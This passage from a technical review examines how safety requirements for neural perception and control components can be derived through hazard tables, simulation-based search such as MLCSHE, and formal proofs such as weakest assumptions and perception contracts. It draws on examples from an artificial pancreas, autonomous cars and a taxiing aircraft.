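If HP and HNP both hold for the same command and context, no R can satisfy both conditions. Thomas's analysis of a valve that isolates a steam generator in a nuclear power plant contains several such conflicts. It uses four two-valued variables, which give 16 contexts: whether a tube has ruptured, whether the feedwater pipe leaks, whether the steam line leaks, and whether the other cooling systems are adequate. In seven contexts, there is a rupture or leak and the other cooling is inadequate, and both closing the valve and leaving it open are hazardous. Training a better controller for the valve would not help in these contexts, because every available behaviour is in K. Thomas writes that the best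 solutions to such conflicts usually involve fundamental changes to the design.

Each hazardous row represents a large set of pairs (u, B): all the runs in which the true state matches the context and the component gives or withholds the command. Some of those runs would end safely. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that if the automatic brake engages early in a take-off, the pilots may switch it off in time, but they still list the action because STPA assumes the worst case. A context table can therefore describe more than K, which premise 1 allows.

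### Rules for an artificial pancreas

A context table can also become a runtime monitor. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues built one for a device that treats type 1 diabetes (*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, 2021). A sensor measures the patient's blood glucose, a controller calculates a dose every five minutes, and a pump delivers the insulin. Too much insulin can lower glucose far enough to cause seizures or death, while too little lets glucose rise, which damages tissue over time.

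The researchers built contexts from four quantities: blood glucose (BG), its rate of change (BG′), the insulin still active in the body, known as insulin on board (IOB), and its rate of change (IOB′). The controller can increase, decrease, stop or maintain the insulin. The hazardous combinations became 12 rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. One of them is

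G( BG > target and BG′ > 0 and IOB′ < 0 and IOB < β₁ ⇒ not "decrease insulin" )

G means the statement must hold throughout the run. The rule forbids reducing insulin when glucose is too high and rising while active insulin is low and falling. Suppose β₁, the threshold for low active insulin, is 1 unit. If a patient's glucose is above target and rising, and active insulin is at 0.8 units and falling, a command to reduce insulin breaks the rule. The same command would not break the rule at 1.5 units, because the insulin already in the body may still bring the glucose down.

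The rules mention only the patient's state and the command, so they contain no reference to how the controller works. Experts can write their general form, but they may not know the thresholds such as β₁. Zhou and colleagues learned these from simulations in which they deliberately corrupted the controller's values, for example by freezing a glucose reading or setting the dose to its maximum. They ran 882 such simulations for each of 20 patient profiles, each covering about 12 hours. A threshold should include all the hazardous examples without being much wider than necessary. If r is the margin by which an example falls inside the threshold, the learning procedure minimises the average of

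e^(−r) + r − 1/(1 + e^(−2r))

over the hazardous examples. The value is about 1.2 when an example lies inside by 2, but about 5.4 when it lies outside by 2. The procedure therefore prefers a threshold that is slightly too wide to one that misses a hazard.

The researchers tested the monitor on the OpenAPS controller with the Glucosym patient simulator, and on a Basal-Bolus controller with the UVA-Padova simulator. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed hazards and false alarms into a single number, where 1 is perfect.

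| Monitor | OpenAPS, Glucosym | Basal-Bolus, UVA-Padova |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with learned thresholds | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Same rules without learned thresholds | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Equations predicting the next glucose value | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Best neural network | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| General medical guidelines | 0.73 | 0.41 |

These scores count individual time steps and allow some tolerance in the timing of an alarm. The rules with learned thresholds reached only 0.83 and 0.87 when scored over longer stretches of each simulation, before and after the fault, with false alarm rates of 12 and 10 per cent. They still beat the neural networks on that measure. On average, they gave about two hours' warning.

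Warning of a hazard is easier than preventing it. When the monitor responded to its alarms by stopping the insulin or giving a fixed maximum dose, it prevented 54 per cent of the hazards and caused eight new ones. A decision tree that responded the same way prevented 40 per cent and caused 227 new ones. Prevention is difficult partly because a pump cannot remove insulin from the body.

The rules also don't specify how much insulin to give. Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023), in *KnowSafe*, measured how much this matters with the same two controllers. Rules alone prevented 50.9 per cent of the hazards, and learned models alone prevented 52.7 per cent. Combining rules with learned models that predicted glucose and calculated doses prevented 92.8 per cent. A description of K is enough to recognise a dangerous command, but choosing a good replacement takes further knowledge.

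### Did the rules carry over?

Zhou and colleagues write that their rules and monitor can work with different controllers that have the same functional specification. Their results support this for the form of the rules, since the same 12 rules worked well in both systems. The results don't show that thresholds learned with one controller would work with another, because the simulated patients changed along with the controller, and the researchers learned each patient's thresholds from that patient's own simulations. To test this directly, researchers could learn the thresholds with OpenAPS, keep them fixed, and then simulate the same patients with the other controller.

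Thresholds learned with OpenAPS might be too lenient for a controller that compensates less for missed insulin. After certain faults that reduced the dose, OpenAPS made up the shortfall with extra insulin and avoided the hazard, so whether a reduced dose led to harm in the training data depended partly on what the controller did next. K does not have this problem because it contains whole sequences of behaviour, including the recovery. A rule about a single command has to assume something about what follows, and it stays independent of the controller only if it assumes the worst case.

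The thresholds transferred poorly between patients. When the researchers learned them from 70 per cent of the patients and tested them on the rest, the monitor missed between 21 and 28 per cent of the hazards, compared with at most 2 per cent for thresholds learned from the same patient. This is consistent with the idea of K, because the patient's body is part of what the controller acts on, so a different body gives a different K. Someone therefore has to learn the thresholds again for each patient, even if the controller never changes.

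The experiment is only indirect evidence about retraining because it tested two conventional control programs, not two trained versions of one network. The patients were simulated and neither ate nor exercised during the runs. The study also assumed correct glucose readings, so the monitor could observe the true context without relying on the controller. A car's monitor has a harder task if it can get the distance to an obstacle only from the network it is supposed to check.

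### What hand analysis misses

A table can only contain the variables somebody thought of, and Thomas accepts that his method still relies on the analyst to identify them. Without a variable for a person in the doorway, the door table would have listed keeping the doors closed at a platform as harmless. The table also grows quickly as variables are added. Ten variables with two values each give 1,024 rows, and most physical quantities have far more than two values.

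Perception networks raise a further difficulty because they produce estimates, not commands. STPA treats a wrong estimate as a possible cause of an unsafe control action. An analyst can conclude that overestimates make the car brake too late, but still has to calculate the 1.8 m limit. The calculation takes one line in the braking example, but it becomes much harder when the errors vary over time and other components, some also learned, react to them.

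Sharifi and colleagues raise a similar objection to two older methods. Fault trees trace an accident back through combinations of failures, while in HAZOP a team considers deviations such as "more", "less" or "late" for each quantity. Sharifi and colleagues consider such expert methods insufficient because components interact in complex ways and learned components are opaque. Zhou and colleagues warn that complete rules may be hard to derive for highly complex systems, and even in their own system the rules worked much better once simulations had supplied the thresholds. For a car in traffic, analysts may also need simulation to find the combinations as well as the thresholds, by searching through scenarios and output sequences that they would not think to list.

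## How can simulation find the hazardous combinations?

In a simulator, engineers can replace the neural network with outputs they choose and see how the rest of the system responds. In the wet-road braking example, a short program reads the true distance to the obstacle, adds a fixed error and passes the sum to the brake controller. An overestimate of 2 m leaves a gap of 1.3 m, which violates the 1.5 m requirement, while an overestimate of 1 m leaves a safe gap of 2.3 m. The engineers then repeatedly test the midpoint between the largest safe error and the smallest unsafe one. Errors of 1.5 and 1.75 m turn out to be safe and 1.875 m violates the requirement, so after five runs they know the limit lies between 1.75 and 1.875 m.

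This is quick because a single number describes the error, and a larger error is always worse. Object detectors are harder to deal with because they can miss a car, report one that isn't there, mislabel it or put it in the wrong place, at any moment and for any length of time. Researchers either pick a few kinds of error by hand or use a search algorithm to construct the detector's outputs.

### Errors chosen by hand

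Nascimento and colleagues simulated six kinds of error at an intersection. The simulator supplies the true positions of the crossing vehicles, a filter removes the vehicles the car could not see, and a model adds ordinary sensor noise. A separate program then corrupts the data before it reaches the controller, which looks for a gap in the traffic. The program can delete a vehicle, add one that doesn't exist, blank out a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide, rotate the positions by 5 to 25 degrees, shift the distances, or delay all the data by about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds. The simulation doesn't use a perception network, so the results apply to any network that makes the same errors and feeds the same controller.

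A blind sector multiplied the odds of a collision by 4.9, almost as much as a missed vehicle. Rotated positions multiplied them by 2.5 and phantom vehicles by 2.2. The smallest distance to another vehicle averaged 7.0 m across all the runs with injected errors and 8.6 m in runs without them.

These figures rank the kinds of error but don't show how large an error the car can tolerate. To shift the distances, for instance, the program multiplied each vehicle's distance from the intersection by 1 + u, drawing u once per run from between −1 and 1. A vehicle 40 m away could therefore appear anywhere from 0 to 80 m away. The analysis pools all these runs, from the harmless to the extreme, which may partly explain why it found no clear effect on collisions. Sorting the runs by u could reveal a limit, as the five braking runs did.

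Engineers can also draw errors at random from a perception error model, which is a statistical model of a perception system's errors. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used handwritten models of this kind to show some limitations of the usual metrics for perception algorithms. *PEM* (2023) instead fitted three models to recorded data, for a camera, a lidar and the two combined, and ran driving simulations with each. With such models, engineers don't have to generate realistic sensor data. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) cites a study of automatic emergency braking which argued that photorealistic simulation may not be essential, as long as the model captures the main features of the errors and their probabilities. A fitted model describes only one perception system,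 so engineers have to refit it after retraining, but they can keep the simulation they use it in.

Two other approaches come closer to a requirement that could apply to any network. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) mentions work by Philipp and colleagues, who verified how much perception error a car could withstand without a collision in a simple scenario, using an error model with few dimensions.

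*CODEI* (2025), a paper on designing a robot's perception and decision-making together, works backwards from the planner, which repeatedly checks whether the robot would collide with something at a given place and time. The method records these checks in simulation, places imaginary objects where they would cause a collision, and traces feasible movements back to where each object would have started. The perception system must be able to detect objects at those starting positions. The list of positions depends on the planner and on how objects move, so it would survive retraining of the detector. But it grows as more simulations run, and may still be incomplete when the engineers stop.

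### Letting a search compose the outputs

Sharifi and colleagues wanted to find dangerous outputs that nobody had thought of. Their method, MLCSHE (ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope), searches for pairs of a scenario and a component behaviour that lie near the edge of K, the set of all hazardous combinations.

MLCSHE was tested on Pylot, a driving program made of separate modules, in the CARLA simulator. Pylot's obstacle detector normally draws a box around each obstacle in the camera image and labels it. Other modules then predict where the obstacles will go, plan a path and control the car. MLCSHE replaces the detector's boxes and labels with invented ones, and the simulation shows whether the car keeps at least 1.5 m from the vehicle in front.

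In early trials the search chose every box at every moment, and the invented obstacles moved at random. Sharifi and colleagues therefore let it choose only the first and last box for each obstacle, and filled in the boxes between them along a straight line. If the left edge of a box starts at pixel 300 and ends at pixel 400, it is at pixel 350 halfway through. Each box needs four coordinates and a time, so an obstacle takes ten values for its two boxes and one for its label (pedestrian or vehicle). Each run could contain up to two invented obstacles, for a total of 22 values.

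The scenario adds seven more dimensions: the curve of the road, its length, the car's starting point, its destination, the density of pedestrians, the time of day and the weather. The search space therefore has 29. Even with only two settings for each, there would be 537 million combinations. At five minutes per simulation, running them one after another would take about 5,000 years.

### Two populations

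An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and breeds the next generation from the best. Cooperative co-evolution, which Potter and De Jong proposed in 1994, splits a large problem into parts and gives each part its own population. MLCSHE uses one population of scenarios and one of output sequences.

Neither can be scored alone. A detector that reports an empty road does no harm if the road is empty, but it may cause a crash behind a stopped car. MLCSHE therefore scores pairs, in rounds that go as follows:

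1. Combine scenarios with output sequences. In the first round, each of the 10 scenarios meets each of the 10 sequences, which makes 100 pairs.
2. Simulate every pair that has not been run before, and record whether it violated the requirement.
3. Score all the pairs recorded so far by their closeness to the hazard boundary.
4. Give each scenario, and each output sequence, the best score of any pair that contains it.
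5. Choose a small archive from each population: the best member, plus up to two random ones that differ enough from it and from each other.
6. Breed new scenarios from old scenarios and new sequences from old sequences, add the archive members, and start again.

The archives reduce the number of simulations needed, because after the first round a new scenario only has to be simulated with the few output sequences in the archive. The random members keep the search from settling too early on one kind of failure.

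To choose a parent, MLCSHE draws a few members at random and keeps the best. A child takes each of its values from one parent or the other, and MLCSHE then makes random changes to the child. If the child is impossible, such as a box that extends beyond the edge of the image, a repair step corrects it.

### Scoring closeness to a blurred boundary

The score compares the share of unsafe points around a pair with an expert's chosen threshold, p_th. MLCSHE estimates that share from all the recorded runs within a fixed distance of the pair. The distance between two pairs is the average of two numbers: the share of categories, such as weather, in which they differ, and the average difference between their numerical values as a fraction of the possible range. It goes from 0 for identical pairs to 1 for pairs that differ as much as possible.

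If k of the n nearby runs are violations, the estimated share is p̂ = k/n. With few runs this estimate is shaky, so MLCSHE calculates a Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for the true share:

(p̂ + γ/2)/(1 + γ) ± z/(1 + γ) × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + γ/(4n) )

Here γ = z²/n, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If L and U are the lower and upper ends of the interval, the score is

fitness = max( |U − p_th|, |L − p_th| ) / max( p_th, 1 − p_th )

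A low score means the pair is close to the boundary. The formula uses whichever end of the interval is further from the threshold, which is the cautious choice, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Sharifi and colleagues give an example with a threshold of 5 per cent. Around one pair, 10 per cent of points are unsafe, give or take 5 percentage points. The upper end of that interval is 15 per cent, so the score is (0.15 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.105. Around another pair, the share is 50 per cent, give or take 10 points. The upper end is 60 per cent and the score is (0.60 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.579, so the first pair is much closer to the boundary.

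The score also improves with more nearby runs, even when the violation rate stays the same. At a rate of 7 per cent and with the same threshold, 7 violations in 100 runs give a score of 0.092, while 14 in 200 give 0.067.

### The experiment

Sharifi and colleagues compared MLCSHE with a random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves whole pairs in a single population. All three used the same score, with a threshold of 10 per cent. The researchers limited each search to 1,300 simulations, or about two and a half days with two running at once, and repeated it ten times.

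They counted distinct boundary solutions, which are pairs that score below a chosen closeness limit and lie more than a chosen distance apart. The table gives the average counts for a distance of 0.1. The second column gives the smallest number of nearby runs with which a pair can meet the limit, and comes from the fitness formula at 95 per cent confidence, not from the experiment.

| Closeness limit | Nearby runs needed | MLCSHE | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
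|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 4,300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | about 470 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 165 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 35 | 166.8 | 66.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 13 | 247.5 | 82.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 315.4 | 94.1 | 19.0 |

No method could have reached a closeness of 0.01 within the budget. With a threshold of 10 per cent, a score of 0.01 requires both ends of the interval to lie within 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 of the threshold, or between 9.1 and 10.9 per cent. With n samples, the interval's half-width is roughly 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/n), so reducing it to 0.009 would take about 4,300 samples around a single point, more than three times the entire budget.

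The same arithmetic helps to explain why the genetic algorithm did best at 0.03. A search can succeed at that value only if it puts more than a third of its runs into one neighbourhood. The genetic algorithm tends to concentrate its runs in one region, whereas MLCSHE's archives make it spread them out. Sharifi and colleagues consider the genetic algorithm's 12 solutions of little use for monitoring because they cover only a small part of the boundary.

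MLCSHE found far more solutions at looser limits, but the counts in the last two rows are hard to interpret. With a threshold of 10 per cent, a pair with 13 nearby runs that were all safe scores 0.14, which passes the 0.15 limit. Some of the 247.5 solutions may therefore have no violations nearby. At a limit of 0.10, a pair needs at least two nearby violations, so the 0.10 row is the best basis for comparison.

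Even there, many of the 166.8 solutions rely on the same runs. Each solution needs at least 35 nearby runs, which would total more than 5,800 without sharing, but the search made only about 1,300. On average, each run must have counted towards more than four solutions. If solutions have to be more than 0.3 apart, MLCSHE finds 17.9, compared with 8.0 for the genetic algorithm and 0.4 for random search. Its lead over the genetic algorithm is too consistent across the ten repeats to be chance. At a closeness of 0.05, its lead is clear only for solutions more than 0.3 apart.

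Some of MLCSHE's lead could come from tuning. Sharifi and colleagues tuned MLCSHE on two standard test problems but used recommended values from the literature for the genetic algorithm. In early trials, however, they found that the genetic algorithm performed worse with more mutation.

A more basic problem is that the Wilson interval assumes independent random draws. The search generates new runs from earlier ones, so the share of violations among these runs may differ from the share in the neighbourhood as a whole. The share also depends on the neighbourhood's radius, which Sharifi and colleagues don't report. A fresh random sample around some of the final solutions would show how accurate the estimated shares are.

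### Does the result survive retraining?

MLCSHE never runs the detector whose outputs it replaces, so retraining that detector cannot change the simulated results. In this sense, the boundary is independent of the network. The experiment doesn't show whether the boundary is useful for a new network, because it includes neither a retrained detector nor a second one. *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the MLCSHE work, lists checking a retrained component against the boundary as future work. No such check appears to have been published since.

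A good test of the recorded boundary would run two detectors separately in the closed loop, in the same scenarios. A useful boundary should predict which runs fail, and about equally well for both detectors.

The thesis states that the boundary stays the same as long as the operational design domain and the system's architecture do. Those two conditions are not quite sufficient. Other networks in the car may process the detector's outputs, for example to predict where a pedestrian will walk. Retraining one of those networks or fitting new brakes could move the boundary without changing the architecture.

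The search includes many behaviours that no real detector would produce in the given scenario. Sharifi and colleagues accept this, partly because it is hard to know in advance which behaviours are unrealistic. Including them does not compromise safety, because an extra entry in a list of hazards cannot hide a real one. But the search may use part of its limited budget on them, and they also affect the share of unsafe points in a neighbourhood.

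I think the behaviours that the encoding leaves out are a more serious problem.

The invented detector reports at most two obstacles, each of which keeps the same label and moves in a straight line across the image. A real detector in city traffic may report a dozen objects, with boxes that jitter or vanish for a few frames. MLCSHE also could not have generated the changing classifications of the pedestrian in the fatal crash described earlier.

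A new network could therefore cause a violation through a behaviour that the search could not try. Coverage is incomplete even within the encoding, since the number of solutions was still rising when the search budget ran out. Engineers can use the dangerous combinations that MLCSHE finds to test a new network or build a monitor, but MLCSHE cannot establish the safety argument's first premise, that the description contains every hazardous combination.

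### What the percentages mean

The fraction of points around a pair that are unsafe does not tell us how often a car will have an accident in such situations, because that also depends on which outputs its detector produces. Suppose 10 per cent of the points are unsafe. A detector whose outputs always fall in the safe 90 per cent would have a violation rate of zero, while one whose outputs always fall in the unsafe 10 per cent would have a rate of 100 per cent, although the boundary is the same for both.

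The share of unsafe points would equal a violation rate only if a network spread its outputs evenly over all the possibilities, which no network does. The share also depends on how the boxes are encoded. If the researchers had described each box by its centre and area instead of its edges, different points would count as neighbours, and the share would change. To estimate an accident rate, engineers need to know how often the car meets each scenario and how often the particular network produces each behaviour there.

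The boundary is also harder to read than a rule. The artificial pancreas monitor contains statements that a doctor can check, whereas MLCSHE returns a list of points with 29 values each. Sharifi and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the violations occurred in simulation whether or not anyone can explain them. But an engineer who has to decide whether an unlisted case resembles a listed one would probably prefer a rule.

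### Cost and reach

The whole experiment took more than 1,800 hours of computing, for one driving program, one detector and one requirement. Sharifi suggests training a surrogate model, a fast approximation that predicts the outcome of a run, and simulating only the cases where its prediction is uncertain. Formal methods might also rule out parts of the space before the search starts. Testing several requirements at once would need a different score.

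The method needs only a system that runs in a simulator, not access to the network's design. Sharifi proposes that certification authorities could use it to examine cars from different manufacturers without seeing confidential details. They would still need a point at which to insert the invented outputs, such as the one in Pylot between the detector and the next module. In an end-to-end driving program, a single network turns sensor data directly into driving commands, so the only outputs to replace are the commands. The search could then find dangerous steering and braking, but not perception errors inside the network.

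### Later searches with two populations

Members of the same research group have since used cooperative co-evolution to test complete driving programs. In *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and Briand (2024) replaced the population of output sequences with a population of changes to the scenario, such as adding a pedestrian or altering the weather. Their method looks for violations of metamorphic relations, which are rules about how behaviour should respond to a change. For example, a car should slow down when visibility gets worse. These rules are useful when the exact correct speed is unknown.

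Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, extended the search to compare two versions of a driving program. If E measures how far a version breaks the rule, the search tries to maximise

| max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0) |

Suppose the rule requires a car to slow down by at least 10 km/h in fog. The old version slows by 8 km/h and the new one by only 3, so they fall short by 2 and 7 km/h, a difference of 5 km/h. A version that slows by 12 km/h obeys the rule, so its shortfall counts as zero. The formula gives the size of the change but not its direction, so engineers have to check which version did worse.

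The method found more distinct and severe differences than the baseline searches when tested in CARLA with the end-to-end driving program InterFuser. It also keeps its test cases close to situations recorded in earlier runs, which makes them more realistic than many of MLCSHE's invented outputs. This restriction may cause it to miss hazards in situations that only the updated car gets into, although engineers can loosen it.

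A further step turns the results into readable rules for when the two versions differ. This is close to what engineers need to find the new hazards in H(m′) \ H(m), but breaking a metamorphic relation does not necessarily violate a safety requirement. Because the method compares two specific versions, its results apply only to that update, and the search has to be repeated after the next one.

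## How can requirements on a perception network be derived by proof?

Searching in a simulator can reveal hazardous combinations, but it cannot guarantee that none have been missed. A proof can provide that guarantee if engineers have a mathematical model of everything except the network. They can usually model the controller, because they know its program, and the vehicle's motion, because it follows known physics. The images and the network are much harder to model, so the proof leaves them out and establishes which estimates from the network the rest of the system can tolerate.

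Safety proofs often leave the requirement on perception unstated. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of guarantees for machines controlled by software, found few explicit assumptions about perception behind the safety guarantees. Many analyses seem to assume accurate sensing.

### Weakest assumptions

Păsăreanu, Mangal and two colleagues derived such a requirement for the taxiing aircraft in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They divided the system into M₁, which contains the controller and the aircraft's motion, and M₂, which contains the camera and the network.

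The researchers modelled M₁ as a labelled transition system, a finite set of states connected by labelled steps. To keep it finite, they sorted positions into bands. The coarsest version has three bands for the offset (left, centre and right, with borders about 2.7 m from the centreline) and three for the heading (left, straight and right, with borders at about 11.7 degrees). The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline, where the taxiway ends, and within 35 degrees of straight ahead, because a larger angle would make manoeuvring hard.

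They first checked M₁ with perfect estimates, which would have exposed faults in the controller itself, and found none. They then let the estimates take any value at any moment, however wrong, and computed which sequences keep the aircraft safe. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Add an error state to M₁, which it enters whenever it violates the requirement. Hide every step except the true states and the estimates.
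2. Work backwards from the error state. If the aircraft's motion alone leads from some state to an error, mark that state as an error too, because no later estimate could prevent it.
3. Merge all the states that the same sequence of true states and estimates could lead to. If any of them is an error, the merged state counts as an error.
4. Add a harmless extra state for sequences that M₁ can never produce, so that the result places no restriction on them.
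5. Delete the error state and every step into it.

What remains is the weakest assumption, A. If P is the safety requirement, the researchers prove that for every possible M₂,

M₂ ⊨ A if and only if M₁ ∥ M₂ ⊨ P

where ⊨ means "satisfies" and ∥ means "running together with". Any camera and network that meet the assumption make the whole system safe, and any that break it make the system unsafe. For the modelled aircraft, A therefore forbids exactly the hazardous behaviours and rejects no safe network. The theorem covers every M₂, including networks that nobody has trained yet.

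### A rule for TaxiNet

With three bands each for offset and heading, the network has nine possible estimates. The controller responds to them as follows.

| Command | Estimates that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Go straight | Centre, pointing straight; left, pointing right; right, pointing left |
| Turn left | Centre, pointing right; right, pointing straight; right, pointing right |
| Turn right | Centre, pointing left; left, pointing straight; left, pointing left |

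Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand band and points to the right. In the model, going straight takes it off the taxiway and turning right takes its heading past 35 degrees, so it has to turn left. The algorithm's output yields a local rule for this position. If the true offset p is between 2.7 and 8 m and the true heading θ is between 11.66 and 35 degrees, the estimates p̂ and θ̂ must satisfy one of these conditions:

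- p̂ is between −2.7 and 2.7 m, and θ̂ is between 11.66 and 35 degrees
- p̂ is between 2.7 and 8 m, and θ̂ is between −11.67 and 11.66 degrees
- p̂ is between 2.7 and 8 m, and θ̂ is between 11.66 and 35 degrees

If an aircraft is 5 m to the right with a heading of 20 degrees, an estimate of 1 m and 15 degrees is acceptable, even though the offset is wrong by 4 m. An estimate of 5 m and −15 degrees has the correct offset but breaks the rule, because the controller would go straight.

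The rule is much easier to meet than a requirement for correct estimates. The researchers measured separately how often TaxiNet confuses the offset bands and the heading bands. If the two kinds of error are independent, the network puts an aircraft in this position into the correct pair of bands only 31 per cent of the time but satisfies the local rule 74 per cent of the time. The errors that matter for safety are the remaining 26 per cent.

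Engineers can check local rules on single images with known positions, in any order. A network that satisfies every rule also satisfies the weakest assumption. A network may also satisfy the weakest assumption while breaking a rule, if it breaks the rule only in positions that the aircraft never reaches with that network in control. The project's industrial partner uses the rules to help write requirements for networks.

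### When the true state is unknown

A simulator can supply the true position for each image, but an aircraft in operation may have only the estimates. The researchers therefore also derived an assumption that refers only to estimates. It never allows more than the full assumption. Without the true states, step 3 merges more states, and an estimate is forbidden if it would be unsafe in at least one position where the aircraft might be.

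In some systems, an assumption about the estimates alone permits no estimate at all, so no network can meet it. Suppose the aircraft may start either on the right pointing right or on the left pointing left. It has to turn left in the first case and right in the second. A rule that refers to the true position can require the appropriate turn, but each of the nine estimates is unsafe from at least one of the two starts.

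In the TaxiNet model, the missing information makes no difference. The aircraft always starts on the centreline pointing straight, and the model contains no wind or other randomness. The estimates determine the commands, which determine the motion, so the true position can be worked out from the estimates already given. This also explains the size of the assumptions. For the coarsest grid, the assumption has seven states because the aircraft can reach only seven of the nine combinations of offset and heading.

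| Offset bands | Possible estimates | States in M₁ | States in the assumption | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

All of these ran on a laptop, but the last doubling of the number of bands made the computation take about 28 times longer, and a car in traffic would need many more quantities than an offset and a heading. The researchers acknowledge that the number of states can grow too fast for the method, and suggest grouping estimates that lead to the same decision.

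The guarantee also applies only to the model. The coarsest grid puts an aircraft 7.9 m to the right with a heading of 34 degrees in the same state as one at 2.8 m and 12 degrees. In the model, both can recover by turning left. At 5 m/s, the real aircraft at 7.9 m would be drifting sideways at 2.8 m/s and would cross the edge almost at once. The first premise of the safety argument, that the description contains every hazardous combination, therefore holds only for the modelled aircraft. A finer grid reduces the gap between the model and the real aircraft, but to close it, the model would have to include every movement the real aircraft can make.

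The same paper demonstrates reuse on a small scale by checking two versions of TaxiNet, one more accurate than the other, against a single assumption. The assumption did not have to be derived again, and only the networks' error rates changed. Neither version met it. The calculated probability of breaking the assumption approached 1 on long runs for both, though much more slowly for the more accurate version.

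### Perception contracts

A weakest assumption restricts whole sequences and, in this form, requires a finite model. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, started a line of work with a simpler kind of requirement that also suits continuous motion. A perception contract assigns to each true state x a set of estimates, M(x). Let o(x, e) be the estimate that the perception system gives in state x under outside conditions e, such as the light. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of a contract:

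- **Conformance:** o(x, e) lies in M(x) for every state and condition under consideration.
- **Correctness:** the system satisfies its safety requirement whenever each estimate lies in M(x), whichever estimate in the set it is.

Together they imply that the system is safe with this network.

For the braking car on a wet road, the contract could be

M(d) = { d̂ : d̂ ≤ d + 1.8 m }

where d is the true distance to the obstacle and d̂ the estimate. Network A conforms to this contract, but network B does not.

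The two conditions correspond to the two premises of the safety argument. Correctness doesn't involve o, so its proof remains valid after retraining. Only conformance, which does involve o, must be checked again. If a third network overestimated by at most 1.5 m, a successful conformance check would complete the safety argument without any new proof.

There is an apparent circularity here. The check has to cover every state that the system could reach with the new network, which is hard to know before the network has been tested. The correctness proof can supply the answer. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define contracts over an invariant set R, meaning a set of safe states that the system never leaves. With a controller g and motion f, correctness becomes

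f(x, g(M(x))) ⊆ R for every x in R

From any state in R, every permitted estimate leads to another state in R, so for any network it is enough to check conformance over R.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues explain in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023) why conformance, unlike correctness, cannot be proved. A proof would need a formal statement of which images can arise from each true state, and nobody has one. Engineers can only test conformance, so the safety of the whole system depends on test data even when correctness has been proved.

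The contract also relies on the estimate keeping its meaning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces between components do not preserve what the exchanged information means. Suppose a new distance network is trained on distances measured from the camera, while the old network was trained on distances measured from the front bumper, 2 m ahead of the camera. The output is still a distance in metres, but every estimate is now 2 m too long for the brake controller, which is more than the 1.8 m that the car can tolerate on a wet road.

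### Contracts fitted to one network

The braking contract came from physics alone. Researchers more often start with data from an existing network, which makes the resulting contract less independent of that network than its definition suggests.

Astorga and colleagues start with images taken from known positions and one network's estimates of those positions. Their algorithm looks for a logical formula that permits all of these estimates and still keeps the system within its invariant set. A decision-tree program proposes a formula, and a verification program looks for a permitted estimate that would take the system out of the set. If it finds one, the decision-tree program tries again with this counterexample. The researchers used the method on an electric vehicle that follows lanes and a farm robot that follows rows of crops. The final correctness proof does not depend on the network,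 but the choice of formula does. Many formulas could be proved correct, and the algorithm picks one that permits this network's errors.

The dependence on the network is stronger in the method of Li and colleagues. M(x) is a ball whose centre and radius vary with the true state. The algorithm fits the centre to the network's average estimate and makes the radius large enough to include a chosen share of the network's estimates.

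Suppose a network places the aircraft 2 m too far to the left at some point of the approach, with a scatter of 0.5 m. The permitted set at that point is a small ball around the wrong position. If retraining made the network's position estimates perfect, they would fall outside this set. The new network would not be unsafe, but the old proof would not apply to it, so engineers would have to fit another contract and repeat the correctness proof. They could avoid some of this work by enlarging each set as far as the proof allows, which would bring the contract closer to a weakest assumption. Li and colleagues acknowledge the difference between their contracts and weakest assumptions, which they describe as "completely agnostic of the actual perception components".

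### Landing an aircraft and flying a drone

Li and colleagues tested their method on a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. It starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point, 120 m above the ground, and descends at 3 degrees. A neural network finds certain points on the runway in each image, and a conventional program calculates the aircraft's position from them. The aircraft must stay within a series of progressively smaller boxes or break off the landing.

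The contract had to contain at least 90 per cent of the estimates. To judge how many samples this takes, the researchers used the bound

p ≥ p̂ − √( −ln δ / (2n) )

where p̂ is the share of n samples that conform, p is the true share, and the bound fails with probability at most δ. A gap of one percentage point with δ at 0.1 per cent requires about 34,500 samples, and they took 40,000. (Strictly, the bound applies to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, whereas the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. With so many of them, this probably makes little difference.)

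If the correctness proof fails, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions in which the estimates are far off, and fits the contract again. This took 12 rounds for the landing aircraft and 23 for the second case, a drone flying through a series of gates in fog and poor light. The drone's perception was so sensitive that the researchers lowered the target to 70 per cent.

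| | Landing aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
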